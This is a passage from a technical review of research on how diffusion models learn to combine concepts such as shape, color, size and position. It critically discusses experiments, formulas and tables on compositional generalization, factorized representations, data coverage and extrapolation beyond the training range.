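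The copying task has no label noise, and the theory assumes enough data to rule out overfitting to individual points. The test point also lies outside the training clusters, while double descent usually concerns new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The training loss falls throughout, because the cross weight that briefly helps at the test point is an error on the training clusters. The reversal would therefore not show up in the training loss or in the error on fresh points from the same clusters.

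In other tasks, performance may not improve a second time. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes transformers that approached a general solution early in training and then moved to one that relied on memorized training tasks.

### The check on diffusion models

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on images by repeating the experiment with small blue circles. Large circles had a diameter of 70 percent of the picture and small ones 30 percent. They kept these sizes fixed and varied the contrast between red and blue from 0.2 to 0.7 across versions of the data. They trained each model for 20,000 steps and again averaged the results over five runs.

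The path showed the same detour as before. The new result was that the error in concept space (the squared distance between the classifier's outputs and the requested values) fell, rose and fell again. Movement along the path also slowed roughly exponentially toward the end, as the one-layer formula predicts.

These results fit the theory, but a simpler cause could produce the same error curve. Early in training the generated images are poor, and the classifier may output 0.5 for both concepts. That would put the model in the middle of the concept space, where the squared distance to small and blue is 0.5. When the images become clear and show small red circles, the output moves to a corner where the squared distance is 1. The error would then rise even though the model had made no early progress toward blue.

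Two further checks could separate the explanations. The first is to look at the five runs individually instead of averaging them. In the theory, the reversal depends on the signs of the starting weights, so some runs should show it and others should not. The second is to measure the hue of small circles early in training. Cross weights should shift the color of a requested small circle slightly toward blue at that stage, whatever color the request specifies.

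### Learning a layered grammar

The copying task treats concepts as independent and assumes plenty of data. In another solvable model, parts instead combine into larger parts, and the number of training examples determines what a network can learn. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols with an artificial grammar with $L$ levels.

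Generation starts from a single hidden symbol at the top. A rule replaces it with $s$ symbols from the level below, and further rules replace each of those in turn. After $L$ levels, the result is a visible string of length $d = s^L$. (Here $s$ counts the parts of a symbol, not clusters.) Each level has $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ equally likely replacements that it shares with no other symbol. The researchers call a symbol's replacements synonyms because they all stand for the same hidden symbol.

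For instance, a grammar with 3 levels, 8 symbols per level, 4 synonyms per symbol and 2 parts per symbol produces strings of 8 symbols. Generating a string takes seven replacements with four options each, so the grammar allows $8 \times 4^7 = 131{,}072$ strings, less than 1 percent of all strings of that length.

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on random samples of such strings, using noise that replaces symbols with random ones. They generated 1,024 new strings from each model and measured what share obeyed the rules at each level. With few training strings, the models learned only the lowest-level rules, which determine which symbols can appear next to each other. With more, they learned the next level, and they learned the rules for the whole string last. A model trained on an intermediate number of strings therefore produced short stretches that were each correct but did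 not fit together.

The theory derives the number of samples from a signal that the network has to detect above chance. Synonyms appear in the same contexts, so a network can recognize them by their statistics and treat them as one hidden symbol, much as some language models give similar representations to words with similar neighbors. The evidence is the correlation between a visible symbol and a group of symbols elsewhere in the string. When the two are connected only through level $\ell$, this correlation has a typical size of about $(v^3 m^{\ell+2})^{-1/2}$. In a sample of $P$ strings, chance alone produces correlations of about $(v^2 m P)^{-1/2}$. Setting the two equal gives

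$$P \approx v\,m^{\ell+1}$$

At the lowest level, the network doesn't have to infer anything from context. It only has to see each permitted group, which takes about $vm$ samples. In the example, ignoring constant factors, the network needs 32 strings to learn the first level, 512 for the second and 2,048 for the third. Those 2,048 strings are less than 2 percent of what the grammar can produce, so a model that has learned all the rules can generate many strings that were not in its training data.

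Each additional level multiplies the required data by $m$ and the length of the string by $s$, so the required data grows as a power of the length instead of exponentially. In the example, doubling the length quadruples the data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) presents this as a way for diffusion models to avoid the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in data that learning generally requires as examples get longer or larger.

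The experiments agree with the formula. In grammars with two levels, the number of strings a model needed before half of its output followed the top rule grew roughly as $m^3$. The researchers also tested how replacing groups of symbols with synonyms affected the networks' internal representations. A network's output began to follow the rules of one level at about the point where its internal representation stopped changing when synonyms from the level below were swapped. This supports the claim that the network merges synonyms before combining them further.

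Favero and colleagues found a similar progression on real data. A text model trained on about 100 million tokens produced disconnected words, while one trained on 10 billion produced text that stayed coherent over longer stretches. For images, they used the layers of a trained classifier to compare generated pictures with real ones. The similarity stopped improving first in the early layers, which respond to local detail, and later in the deeper layers. Nobody knows the grammar of photographs, so these tests can confirm the order from local to global but not the predicted number of samples.

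The grammar experiments are also an easier test than the small blue circle, because Favero and colleagues drew their training strings at random from all those the grammar allows and did not deliberately withhold any pairing of parts.

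## Separate internal representations of horizontal and vertical position

A network that stores color and size separately could combine any color with any size it has learned. The experiments on colored shapes tested for this separation mainly through the generated images. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also examined the network's activations. They trained small diffusion models to draw one dark, blurry spot (a Gaussian blob) at a requested horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$.

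The images were 32 by 32 pixels. In the standard training set, the blob's center varied in steps of 0.1 pixel along both axes, which gives 102,400 images. The conditioning vector contained separate encodings of $x$ and $y$. A generated image counted as correct if its darkest pixel was less than one pixel from the requested center along each axis.

### Two ways to store a position

A joint code represents each location as a separate item. A factorized representation encodes $x$ and $y$ in separate directions or subspaces of the activations, so what the network learns about $x$ applies at every $y$.

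Whether the model uses a joint or a factorized code affects how much training data it needs. With $N$ values for each of $K$ concepts, the model has to learn about $N^K$ items for a joint code and about $KN$ for a factorized one. For 32 positions on each of two axes, that is 1,024 items versus 64. A third concept with 32 values would raise these numbers to 32,768 and 96. A real network may need many images to learn each item.

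### A picture with joined edges

On an ordinary canvas, the shape of the activations can't show whether the network encodes horizontal and vertical position jointly or separately, because both codes would form a flat sheet. Liang and colleagues therefore joined the left edge of the canvas to the right and the top to the bottom, so that a blob leaving on one side reappears on the other. Each coordinate then runs around a circle, and the two circles together form a torus.

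A torus can take different shapes. Writing $x$ and $y$ as angles $u$ and $v$, the familiar doughnut surface in three dimensions is

$$\bigl((R+r\cos v)\cos u,\;(R+r\cos v)\sin u,\;r\sin v\bigr)$$

and the Clifford torus in four dimensions is

$$(\cos u,\;\sin u,\;\cos v,\;\sin v)$$

In the Clifford torus, the first two numbers depend only on $x$ and the last two only on $y$, so the code is factorized. On the doughnut, changing the horizontal angle $u$ moves the code around a circle of radius $R + r\cos v$, where $v$ is the vertical angle. The same horizontal shift therefore changes the code by an amount that depends on the vertical position, so the code is joint.

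The researchers first used persistent homology to check that the activations formed a torus. This method links points at gradually increasing distances and records which connected pieces, loops and cavities last longest. A torus has one piece, two independent loops and one cavity, and the trained model's activations showed this pattern. Both kinds of torus have the same topology, so the researchers had to measure their geometry to tell them apart.

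One such measurement was the effective dimension. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal component, the effective dimension is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This equals 4 for an evenly sampled Clifford torus, which has four equal variances, and cannot exceed 3 for a doughnut. In the model, it rose early in training, then fell and settled around 7 after 200 epochs. The four largest components began to stand out from the rest, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a sign of the four-dimensional torus.

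They also compared loops on the torus. Each loop comes from fixing either $x$ or $y$ and moving the blob through all values of the other. They found the plane that best fit each loop, then measured the planes' orientations.

| Planes compared | Ideal Clifford torus | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A loop with $x$ fixed and a loop with $y$ fixed | perpendicular | mostly perpendicular |
| Two loops with $x$ fixed at different values | parallel | close to perpendicular |
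| Two loops with $y$ fixed at different values | parallel | close to perpendicular |

Only the first row matches the Clifford torus. Liang and colleagues call the model's code "hyper-factorized", meaning that it separates $x$ from $y$ and also separates different values of the same coordinate. On their account, the model represents positions more like categories that overlap with their neighbors than like points on a continuous line. This would also explain why the effective dimension was 7 instead of 4.

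### Is the code really factorized?

The last two rows of the table can also be read as evidence against factorization. A loop with $x$ fixed shows how the network represents $y$ at that $x$. If the plane of the loop changes with $x$, the code for $y$ depends on $x$, which should not happen in a factorized representation.

An extreme joint code, with a separate unit for every location, would produce the same pattern. One example is the code made up of the 1,024 pixel values in pictures of a single black pixel. Pictures with the dot in column 5 and pictures with it in column 20 have no dark pixels in common, so their loops lie in perpendicular spaces. A column and a row share just one pixel, so their loops are nearly perpendicular too.

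That code has about a thousand dimensions, far more than 7, but broader units would reduce the number. Suppose units cover the joined canvas evenly, and each has a Gaussian response to nearby blobs that falls to half at a distance of 6 pixels. The effective dimension is then about 7, and four components stand out. The measurements therefore show that the network built an orderly map of positions, but not that it gave each coordinate its own code. A more direct test would move the blob from $x = 5$ to $x = 20$ at many heights. If the code is factorized, the activations should change in the same way each time.

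*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, suggested a joint representation of horizontal and vertical position. It described three phases of training. At first the activations had no clear structure. They then formed a two-dimensional sheet with the positions out of order, and the model usually drew one blob in the wrong place. Finally the sheet became ordered and the blobs appeared where requested.

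One test for separate codes used models trained on horizontal positions 0.1 pixel apart and vertical positions a full pixel apart. A model with separate codes was expected to learn the two coordinates at different rates. Instead, when one coordinate could be read more or less accurately from the activations, so could the other. The models also generally drew the vertical position more accurately, even though its training positions were farther apart.

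This is weak evidence for a joint code. The grid had 320 horizontal values and 32 vertical ones, so each vertical value appeared in 320 images and each horizontal value in only 32. Every image also trained both coordinates through the same layers, which could link their progress even if the final codes were separate.

### Unseen positions and unseen pairs

To test generalization, Liang and colleagues replaced the blob with a cross, the sum of a vertical stripe at $x$ and a horizontal stripe at $y$. They withheld every cross with $x$ or $y$ between 13 and 19, leaving out two bands that covered about a third of the canvas.

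When a request had $x$ inside the gap and $y$ outside it, the model usually placed the horizontal stripe correctly and the vertical one wrongly. With only $y$ inside the gap, the errors were reversed, and with both inside, the model did poorly on both stripes. The researchers conclude that diffusion models compose well but interpolate poorly.

The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Every request in the gap included a position that no training image had shown, so none of them tested a held-out combination of familiar values. The result does show that the model could still draw a familiar $y$ when $x$ was unfamiliar.

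Another experiment tested new pairings directly by withholding only a square region of the canvas from training. Each $x$ and $y$ in the square still appeared elsewhere in the training data. With crosses, accuracy stayed fairly high for every size of square tested, whether the square was in the center or a corner. With blobs, accuracy declined slowly as a central square grew and quickly as a corner square grew.

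Crosses are easier because they are sums. If $P(x,y)$ is the picture of a cross, then

$$P(x,y) = P(x,y') + P(x',y) - P(x',y')$$

for any other positions $x'$ and $y'$. A network can therefore produce an unseen cross by adding and subtracting pictures it already knows. A blob is the product of two stripes, dark only where both are dark. The same sum would put blobs at $(x,y')$ and $(x',y)$ but none at the requested $(x,y)$.

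When Liang and colleagues withheld a single band of $x$ values from training, accuracy inside the band fell gradually as it widened. Sethi and colleagues later succeeded with circle sizes between those used in training, which also suggests that interpolation can work when the training values are close together.

### Training on one axis at a time

Liang and colleagues then filled the gaps with pictures of single stripes, which they made by placing the center of the cross outside the visible picture so that only one of its arms appeared. The conditioning vector still had two coordinates, and the stripes covered every position on each axis. A request inside the gap now required only a new pairing of horizontal and vertical positions that the stripes already covered separately.

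| Training images | Result for crosses inside the gap |
|---|---|
| Crosses outside the gap | unseen coordinates mostly wrong |
| Crosses outside the gap and single stripes everywhere | both coordinates mostly right |
| Single stripes only | usually one stripe, with the other missing |

The model trained only on stripes had seen all the parts but no example of how to combine them. Very few examples were enough to teach it to combine them. A model trained on stripes plus crosses at the edge of the picture, where the overlap of the stripes was only partly visible, did at least as well as the one trained on many complete crosses.

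Training on stripes helped with blobs too, even though the model had to learn to multiply the stripes instead of adding them. A model trained on blobs outside the gap and stripes everywhere placed up to 70 percent of blobs correctly inside the gap. Keeping only 20 percent of the blob images gave similar results.

To measure the saving in training data, the researchers withheld a central square covering 20 percent of the blob positions and varied the picture width, $N$. The number of training images a model needed to reach 60 percent accuracy grew roughly as $N^2$ with blobs alone and roughly as $N$ with blobs and stripes.

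The conference version overstates this result by calling it an exponential gain in efficiency. Going from $N^2$ to $N$ is a polynomial saving. The saving would be exponential in the number of concepts if the pattern held for many concepts, but the experiment had only two.

This method requires pictures that show one concept without the other. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but no picture can show an object's color without giving the object some shape or extent.

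### Percolation and overlapping blobs

Liang and colleagues also asked how much data a model needs to form an ordered map of positions. They drew on percolation theory, which studies when items join into large clusters. As items become denser, a cluster spanning the whole system appears around a critical density, and this change is sharper in larger systems.

Here the items are training images, and two images are connected if their blobs overlap enough. The hypothesis is that the network learns from this overlap which positions are neighbors. If the training images form only small, separate clusters, the network cannot learn where the clusters lie relative to each other. Once most images belong to one cluster, it can learn a single map of positions.

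The researchers simulated this on a grid of 1,024 positions. They kept a random fraction of the positions, connected blobs whose overlap exceeded 0.005, and measured the largest cluster. For their measure, the overlap of two equal blobs at distance $d$ works out to

$$e^{-d^2/(16\sigma^2)}$$

if one ignores the effect of individual pixels. Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the blob. Solving for an overlap of 0.005 gives the greatest distance at which two blobs count as connected.

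| Blob width $\sigma$ (pixels) | Greatest connecting distance (pixels) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 |

The narrowest blobs can never connect, because neighboring grid positions are a full pixel apart. Wide blobs connect even when few are left.

The researchers then trained diffusion models on growing fractions of the same grid, keeping the number of training batches constant. Models generally needed more of the grid when the blobs were narrow, as the hypothesis predicts. Results varied widely at widths of 0.3 and 0.5, and neither the simulation nor the experiment showed a sharp threshold. With a width of 0.1, the models still learned the task from 80 or 90 percent of the positions, although the simulation predicted no cluster. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise in diffusion training, which spreads a one-pixel dot over a wider area.

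The experiment measured how accuracy depends on the number and width of the blobs, so it does not show when the codes for $x$ and $y$ become separate. The connection to percolation is still an analogy, because the researchers chose the cutoff of 0.005 that best fitted the experimental results.

Blob width affects squared error as well as overlap. A blob with a width of 1.0 has about six times the total squared darkness of a single-pixel dot, so the network's squared error from leaving it out is about six times as large. Park and colleagues' concept signal would therefore also predict faster learning with wider blobs. Overlap is also not enough for interpolation, since the model couldn't fill the missing band even though crosses on opposite sides of it overlap along their horizontal stripes. A better test would keep the number and width of the blobs fixed and vary only whether they form one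 cluster or several.

### Does a factorized code cause generalization?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether factorized representations, often called disentangled, help networks handle new combinations. Liang and colleagues list Higgins and colleagues (2017) and Burgess and colleagues (2018), who trained variational autoencoders to separate the factors behind an image, among those who found or expected a benefit. They contrast these with Montero and colleagues (2021) and Xu and colleagues (2022), who found little correlation between how well a model separated the factors and how well it combined them. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, with benefits in specific settings.

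Some of this disagreement arises because studies use different tests. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) says that studies reporting well-separated factors often don't check whether the model can produce held-out combinations.

In their own experiment, they gave $x$ and $y$ to an image-generating network through separate input units, so it did not have to learn a separate code for each. The network was an ordinary convolutional decoder, which draws the picture in a single pass instead of by removing noise. They withheld all blobs in a central square or a corner of the picture from training. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ still appeared in the training data, but the network largely failed inside the withheld region. This happened with several encodings of the coordinates.

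When asked for a blob it had not seen in training, the network drew several blobs that lined up with the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. These errors show that it had learned to add together remembered pictures that shared one of the coordinates, which works for crosses but not for blobs. The 2025 paper notes that diffusion models had made similar errors in earlier work.

To see where the separation was lost, the researchers measured how each layer's activations change when the blob moves slightly. Let $g_{xy}$ be the dot product of the changes caused by a small horizontal and a small vertical move, and let $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ be the squared lengths of those changes. Their factorization score is

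$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}$$

The score equals 1 when the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are identical. It fell gradually through the layers, and the map of positions became especially distorted in the withheld region. A high score doesn't prove that the coordinates have separate units, because a correct picture of a round blob also scores 1 even though its pixels encode the two coordinates jointly.

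Two changes made the network generalize. The first gave each value of $x$ and $y$ its own picture-sized map inside the network and penalized complicated maps. The maps then developed stripes along the axes. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on trained positions and the highest on withheld ones.

The second change was to train on stripes. This decoder could draw crosses in the withheld region after seeing only single stripes, which the 2024 diffusion model could not do. With some blobs added to the training set, it learned to draw blobs there as well. The data needed for 90 percent accuracy grew roughly as $N^3$ with blobs alone and as $N$ with stripes included. The mixed training set had about $7N$ blobs and $2N$ stripes, or 288 images when each image is 32 pixels wide.

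These results led Liang and colleagues to revise their explanation of why stripes help. Their 2024 paper had linked the benefit to factorized representations, but the decoder had a factorized input from the start and still failed without stripes. They now argue that the network must also learn to draw each coordinate separately in image space. The conditioning vectors in the colored-shape experiments also listed the concepts separately, so a factorized input cannot explain why some of those models generalized and others did not.

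A factorized code could still be necessary even if it is not sufficient. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that it is, for networks that recognize concepts in images. They consider a fixed image encoder and a simple linear classifier that reads each concept from its output. They require the classifier to work on every combination after training on only some of them, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it saw. For concepts with two values, they prove that the code for an image must then be a sum of one vector per concept:

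$$z = u_1(c_1) + u_2(c_2) + \dots + u_k(c_k)$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$. Changing one concept must also move the code in a direction perpendicular to its movement when any other concept changes.

One permitted training set consists of a starting combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. With $k = 3$, this is the layout of Okawa and colleagues' cube. The proof relies on the requirement of identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization. They found that, in practice, three families of large image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) had partly factorized codes, and that more factorized codes were associated with better accuracy on unseen combinations.

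The correlation doesn't show the direction of causation, but it is compatible with the decoder's failure. The theorem describes the code from which a linear classifier reads the concepts. An image generator has to turn such a code into pixels, and in the blob experiments the separation broke down in the layers that perform this conversion.

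## How many combinations must be seen, and what lies beyond the training range

In most of the earlier experiments, researchers withheld a few chosen combinations or one region of the canvas. Sethi and colleagues instead varied how much of the grid a model saw in training. Their framework, the Visual Generative Lab, covers six concepts, which they call skills: size, position, rotation, count, shape and color. A program draws simple objects on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas, and diffusion transformers with about 22 million weights learn from these pictures alone. Fixed rules then score the images the models generate.

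Each concept value enters the transformer as an extra token alongside the tokens for the image patches. A small network that starts with a linear layer computes the token for a number such as a radius. Shapes and colors have no order, so the model learns a separate token for each one.

The researchers sort requests for two concepts into four categories. In the example below, the training pictures show radii from 6 to 14 pixels and horizontal positions up to 7 pixels right of the center.

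| Category | Example of a request | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A | radius 10 at position 0, a trained combination | nothing |
| B | radius 14 at position 7, a held-out combination | the pairing |
| C | radius 18 at position 7 | one value |
| D | radius 18 at position 14 | both values |

Category B tests compositional generalization, while C and D test extrapolation.

### More combinations or more copies

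For the main experiment, Sethi and colleagues used four shapes and eight colors, which make 32 combinations. They trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of these, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. For a given total, training on more combinations meant fewer images of each. The number of images per combination ranged from 208 (5,000 images of 24 combinations) to 1,875 (15,000 images of 8).

At every budget, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose with the number of trained combinations. Tripling the number of images without adding combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. Models trained on 10,000 images of 24 combinations drew all the held-out combinations correctly. Concept distance cannot explain the difference, because with two concepts every held-out combination of familiar values is at distance 1.

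Training on only 8 combinations made the test unusually hard. Every color had to appear in training, so each of the eight colors appeared with exactly one shape. A model could then fit all the training images by using the color label and ignoring the shape label, and more copies would not correct this. The models trained on 24 combinations were so accurate that they had little room to improve. The 16-combination models are therefore the fairest test of extra copies, but even they had at least 312 images of each combination. The experiment doesn't show what happens with very few copies, where Okawa and colleagues found that adding images did help.

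A similar problem affects an experiment in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), which trained image classifiers to name two concepts in a picture, such as a digit and its color. When each concept had three values and each value was paired with only one value of the other concept, accuracy was 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on trained ones, even with four times as much training data. But the two concepts always changed together in those pictures, so more pictures like them could not help. In the paper's other, more informative experiments, pairing each value with more values of the other concept improved accuracy on unseen combinations.

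### A rule of thumb for shapes and colors

Sethi and colleagues also varied the size of the grid, using four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colors with about 15,000 images each time. They summarize the results by $k$, the average number of colors in which each shape appeared:

$$k = \frac{\text{trained combinations}}{\text{shapes}} = \text{coverage} \times \text{colors}$$

Accuracy on held-out combinations was about 40 percent at $k = 2$, between 59 and 100 percent at $k = 4$, and 100 percent at $k = 6$ and above. With four shapes and eight colors, $k = 2$ means 8 trained combinations and $k = 6$ means 24, or three quarters of the grid. With sixteen colors, $k = 6$ would still mean 24 combinations, but only 37.5 percent of the grid.

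The rule is based on twelve settings, some with a single training run, and the total number of trained combinations predicts the results almost as well as $k$ does. Training on 32 combinations from a grid of 16 shapes and 8 colors could show which predicts better. In this setting $k$ is 2, so the rule predicts about 40 percent, while the total suggests 100 percent, which every setting with 32 trained combinations has reached so far.

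Results also varied widely between runs. At $k = 4$ with four shapes and eight colors, accuracy on held-out combinations was 100 percent in two of three runs and 68.8 percent in the third. Changing which combinations were withheld produced no more variation than there was between runs.

Six also cannot be a universal requirement, because some models in the experiment with small blue circles generalized even though each size could appear in at most two colors.

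### How much coverage should be enough

Theory gives lower numbers, because it assumes more about the model. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied pictures that a program makes in two steps. It first draws each component separately, then combines the drawings:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = C\bigl(\varphi_1(z_1), \varphi_2(z_2)\bigr)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ describe two small figures, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ draw them, and $C$ lays one drawing over the other. If $C$ adds the drawings, changing the first figure changes the picture in the same way whatever the second figure is, so seeing the change once is enough.

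Their theorem extends this to figures that hide parts of each other. It guarantees correct pictures for all combinations under three main conditions, besides some technical ones:

- Every version of each figure appears somewhere in training.
- The training pictures reveal each figure completely. If one figure covers part of another, other pictures must show the covered part.
- The model uses the same combining step $C$ as the program and fits the training pictures perfectly.

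The last condition is the hardest to meet. Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks on pictures in which one figure kept a basic form while the other varied. Both networks received the exact properties of the figures and drew the picture in one pass, without a diffusion process. The first network drew the figures separately and then overlaid them, and it explained 95 percent of the variation in pictures across all combinations. The second, which had no such separation, fitted its training pictures about equally well but did worse across all combinations than always guessing the average picture. Most diffusion models resemble the second network, so a training set that meets the first two conditions doesn't guarantee that they will generalize.

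For colored shapes, a more useful assumption concerns probabilities instead of pixels. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) considers models in which the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term per concept, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image. One term might measure how triangular the object is and another how blue. Under this assumption,

$$\log p(x\mid\text{blue triangle}) = \log p(x\mid\text{red triangle}) + \log p(x\mid\text{blue circle}) - \log p(x\mid\text{red circle}) + \text{constant}$$

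so three trained combinations determine the fourth. The new combination can then serve as a step toward others. The paper proves that such models can extrapolate to all combinations within reach of these additions and subtractions, which it calls the discrete affine hull of the training data. The guarantee covers image generation too, but the paper offers a practical method only for classification.

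With two concepts, such as shape and color, a simple graph is enough to work out which combinations are within reach. Each shape and each color is a point, and each trained combination is a link between two points. A held-out combination is within reach if a chain of links connects its shape to its color. Connecting all $S$ shapes and $C$ colors takes at least $S + C - 1$ combinations. The table applies this count to the results of Sethi and colleagues, leaving out five larger training sets that all reached 100 percent.

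| Shapes and colors | Trained combinations | Average colors per shape ($k$) | Fewest that could link everything | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 38% |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 2 | 15 | 42% |
| 4 and 16 | 16 | 4 | 19 | 59% |
| 4 and 8 | 16 | 4 | 11 | 90% |
| 8 and 8 | 32 | 4 | 15 | 100% |
| 8 and 16 | 32 | 4 | 23 | 100% (one run) |
| 4 and 8 | 24 | 6 | 11 | 100% |

The three poor results come from training sets that had too few combinations to link all the shapes and colors, or only one more than the minimum. A random choice of 16 combinations can easily leave some of eight shapes and eight colors unconnected. This also explains why $k = 4$ gave such different results, which the rule of thumb does not. Still, the pattern comes from only a few settings, and the results did not match the theory exactly. In theory, models trained on 8 combinations should not be able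 to infer any held-out combination, yet they drew 38 percent of them correctly.

Uselis and colleagues reached a similar count for classifiers. They proved that if a network's code for an image is a sum of one vector per concept, and these vectors are sufficiently independent, two partners per value are enough for a linear classifier to recognize every unseen combination. But when they trained networks from scratch, codes close to such sums appeared only when the training data covered more than about three quarters of the combinations. A network that must learn to separate the concepts from the same pictures therefore seems to need many more combinations than one that already represents them separately.

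### Some pairs are much harder than others

Sethi and colleagues repeated the test with eight pairs of concepts, training six models for each pair at each level of coverage. The table gives accuracy on held-out combinations for the concept that was harder for the models at low or high coverage.

| Pair | Concept scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and position | color | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
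| Color and shape | shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Position and size | size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Color and count | count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and shape | shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape | size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

In these experiments, each combination had a fixed number of images, so higher coverage also meant more images and longer training, which could explain the results. The fixed-budget experiment rules out this explanation for color and shape, but nobody has run it for the other pairs.

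Results for color and shape were far better here at a nominal 25 percent than in the fixed-budget experiment. These models trained on 11 combinations instead of 8, with only about 3,400 images. With 11 combinations and eight colors, at least one color must appear with more than one shape, so the color label no longer predicts the shape perfectly. The two sets of models also differed in other training details, so the extra combinations may not explain the whole difference.

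Size and shape are hard to combine because the same radius gives each shape a different area. At a radius of 12, the program draws a circle of about 452 square pixels, a square of 576, a diamond of 288 and a triangle of 249. Learning the correct size for circles is therefore not enough to draw triangles at the correct size. At 75 percent coverage, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of radius 12 that the models drew about 8 percent too large. The rule allows an error of about 5 percent, so many of these failures were near misses.

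Shape and count were the only pair in which neither concept's score improved with coverage. The shape score is low partly because the scoring rule rejects touching objects. The program drew the objects in a row with gaps of 2.5 pixels. The models spaced objects correctly in trained combinations, but at the highest coverage, some objects touched in 79 percent of the images of untrained combinations.

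The grid for this pair was also very small, with 12 combinations, so 75 percent coverage left only three for the test. When asked for four objects, one more than in any training picture, the same models drew the right shape in 51.5 percent of images. The result for familiar counts may therefore depend heavily on which three combinations the researchers withheld.

### Beyond the training range

To study single concepts, Sethi and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 images that varied one concept at a time. For comparison, they also scored a rule that always copies the nearest training value. The table gives the results in percent, with the copying rule's score in brackets.

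| Concept | Training values | Values outside the range | Unseen values inside | Values outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radii 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 | 96.8 (about 70) | 51.5 (7.1) |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the center on each axis | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels farther out | 97.4 (100) | 29.7 (0) |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining angles | 100 (100) | 68.0 (11.2) |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | none exist | 52.5 (0) |

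The models did more than copy their training examples, but they worked only slightly beyond the training range. All three size models drew circles correctly at a radius of 24 pixels, and all failed from 27 upward, where the circles began to look square. Models trained on smaller circles had lower limits and those trained on larger circles had higher ones, so the limit depends on distance from the training values rather than on size itself. For position, accuracy fell from 49 percent at 4.6 pixels outside the range to 11 percent at 5.8 pixels, and the models often placed the circle too close to the training area.

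How well a model draws arrows at angles outside its training range can depend heavily on chance. Ten models trained on the same images from different random starts were equally accurate inside the range. Outside it, four had average errors below 2°, three between 8° and 15°, and three above 40°. Near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range, the worst models drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. Accuracy on familiar angles therefore does not show whether a model will fail in this way.

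Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with the number of training steps nearly constant, didn't improve extrapolation either. Any difference was within the variation between runs.

### Which design choices matter

The way numbers were encoded had a large effect on accuracy outside the training range. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a sinusoidal code, which represents a number by waves of many frequencies, accuracy on sizes outside the range fell from 51.5 to 7.1 percent, the same score as copying. Accuracy on unseen rotations outside the range fell from 68.0 to 26.6 percent. The linear layer may help because it preserves the order of the values, so that a radius of 25 continues the pattern of 19 and 20.

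Other changes helped some concepts and hurt others. The table gives accuracy outside the training range in percent.

| Model | Size | Position | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 51.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| Concept values adjust every layer instead of entering as tokens | 31.0 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| Model works on compressed images | 7.1 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 48.8 |
| Model with about 306 million weights | 44.5 | 42.5 | 62.0 | 72.1 |

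Many of these differences are uncertain because most averages come from three runs, and the standard deviation for count in the standard model was 34.5 points. The loss from compression is clearer for size and position, but part of it may come from the drop in image tokens, from 1,024 to 16, that accompanied compression. A compressed model with 64 tokens reached 36.1 percent on size, but still only 18.5 percent on rotation.

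A U-Net of equal size did better on count (79.6 percent) but scored only 11.2 percent on rotation, which again matches the score of the copying rule. No design was best for every concept, and making the model almost fourteen times larger did not remove the limits.

### When an unfamiliar position spoils the rest

If a model handled concepts independently, an unfamiliar value for one concept would cause mistakes only in that concept. Sethi and colleagues tested this with a model trained on size, position, shape and color together. They moved either size or position outside the training range and kept the other values familiar.

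| Requested values | Size correct (%) | Position correct (%) | Shape correct (%) | Color correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in range | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Size out of range | 54.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position out of range | 79.5 | 0 | 32.0 | 100 |

An unfamiliar size reduced accuracy only on size, but an unfamiliar position also reduced accuracy on size and shape. The same happened in models trained on two concepts at 75 percent coverage. With position out of range, accuracy fell from almost 100 to 8.9 percent on familiar sizes and from 100 to 54.4 percent on familiar angles.

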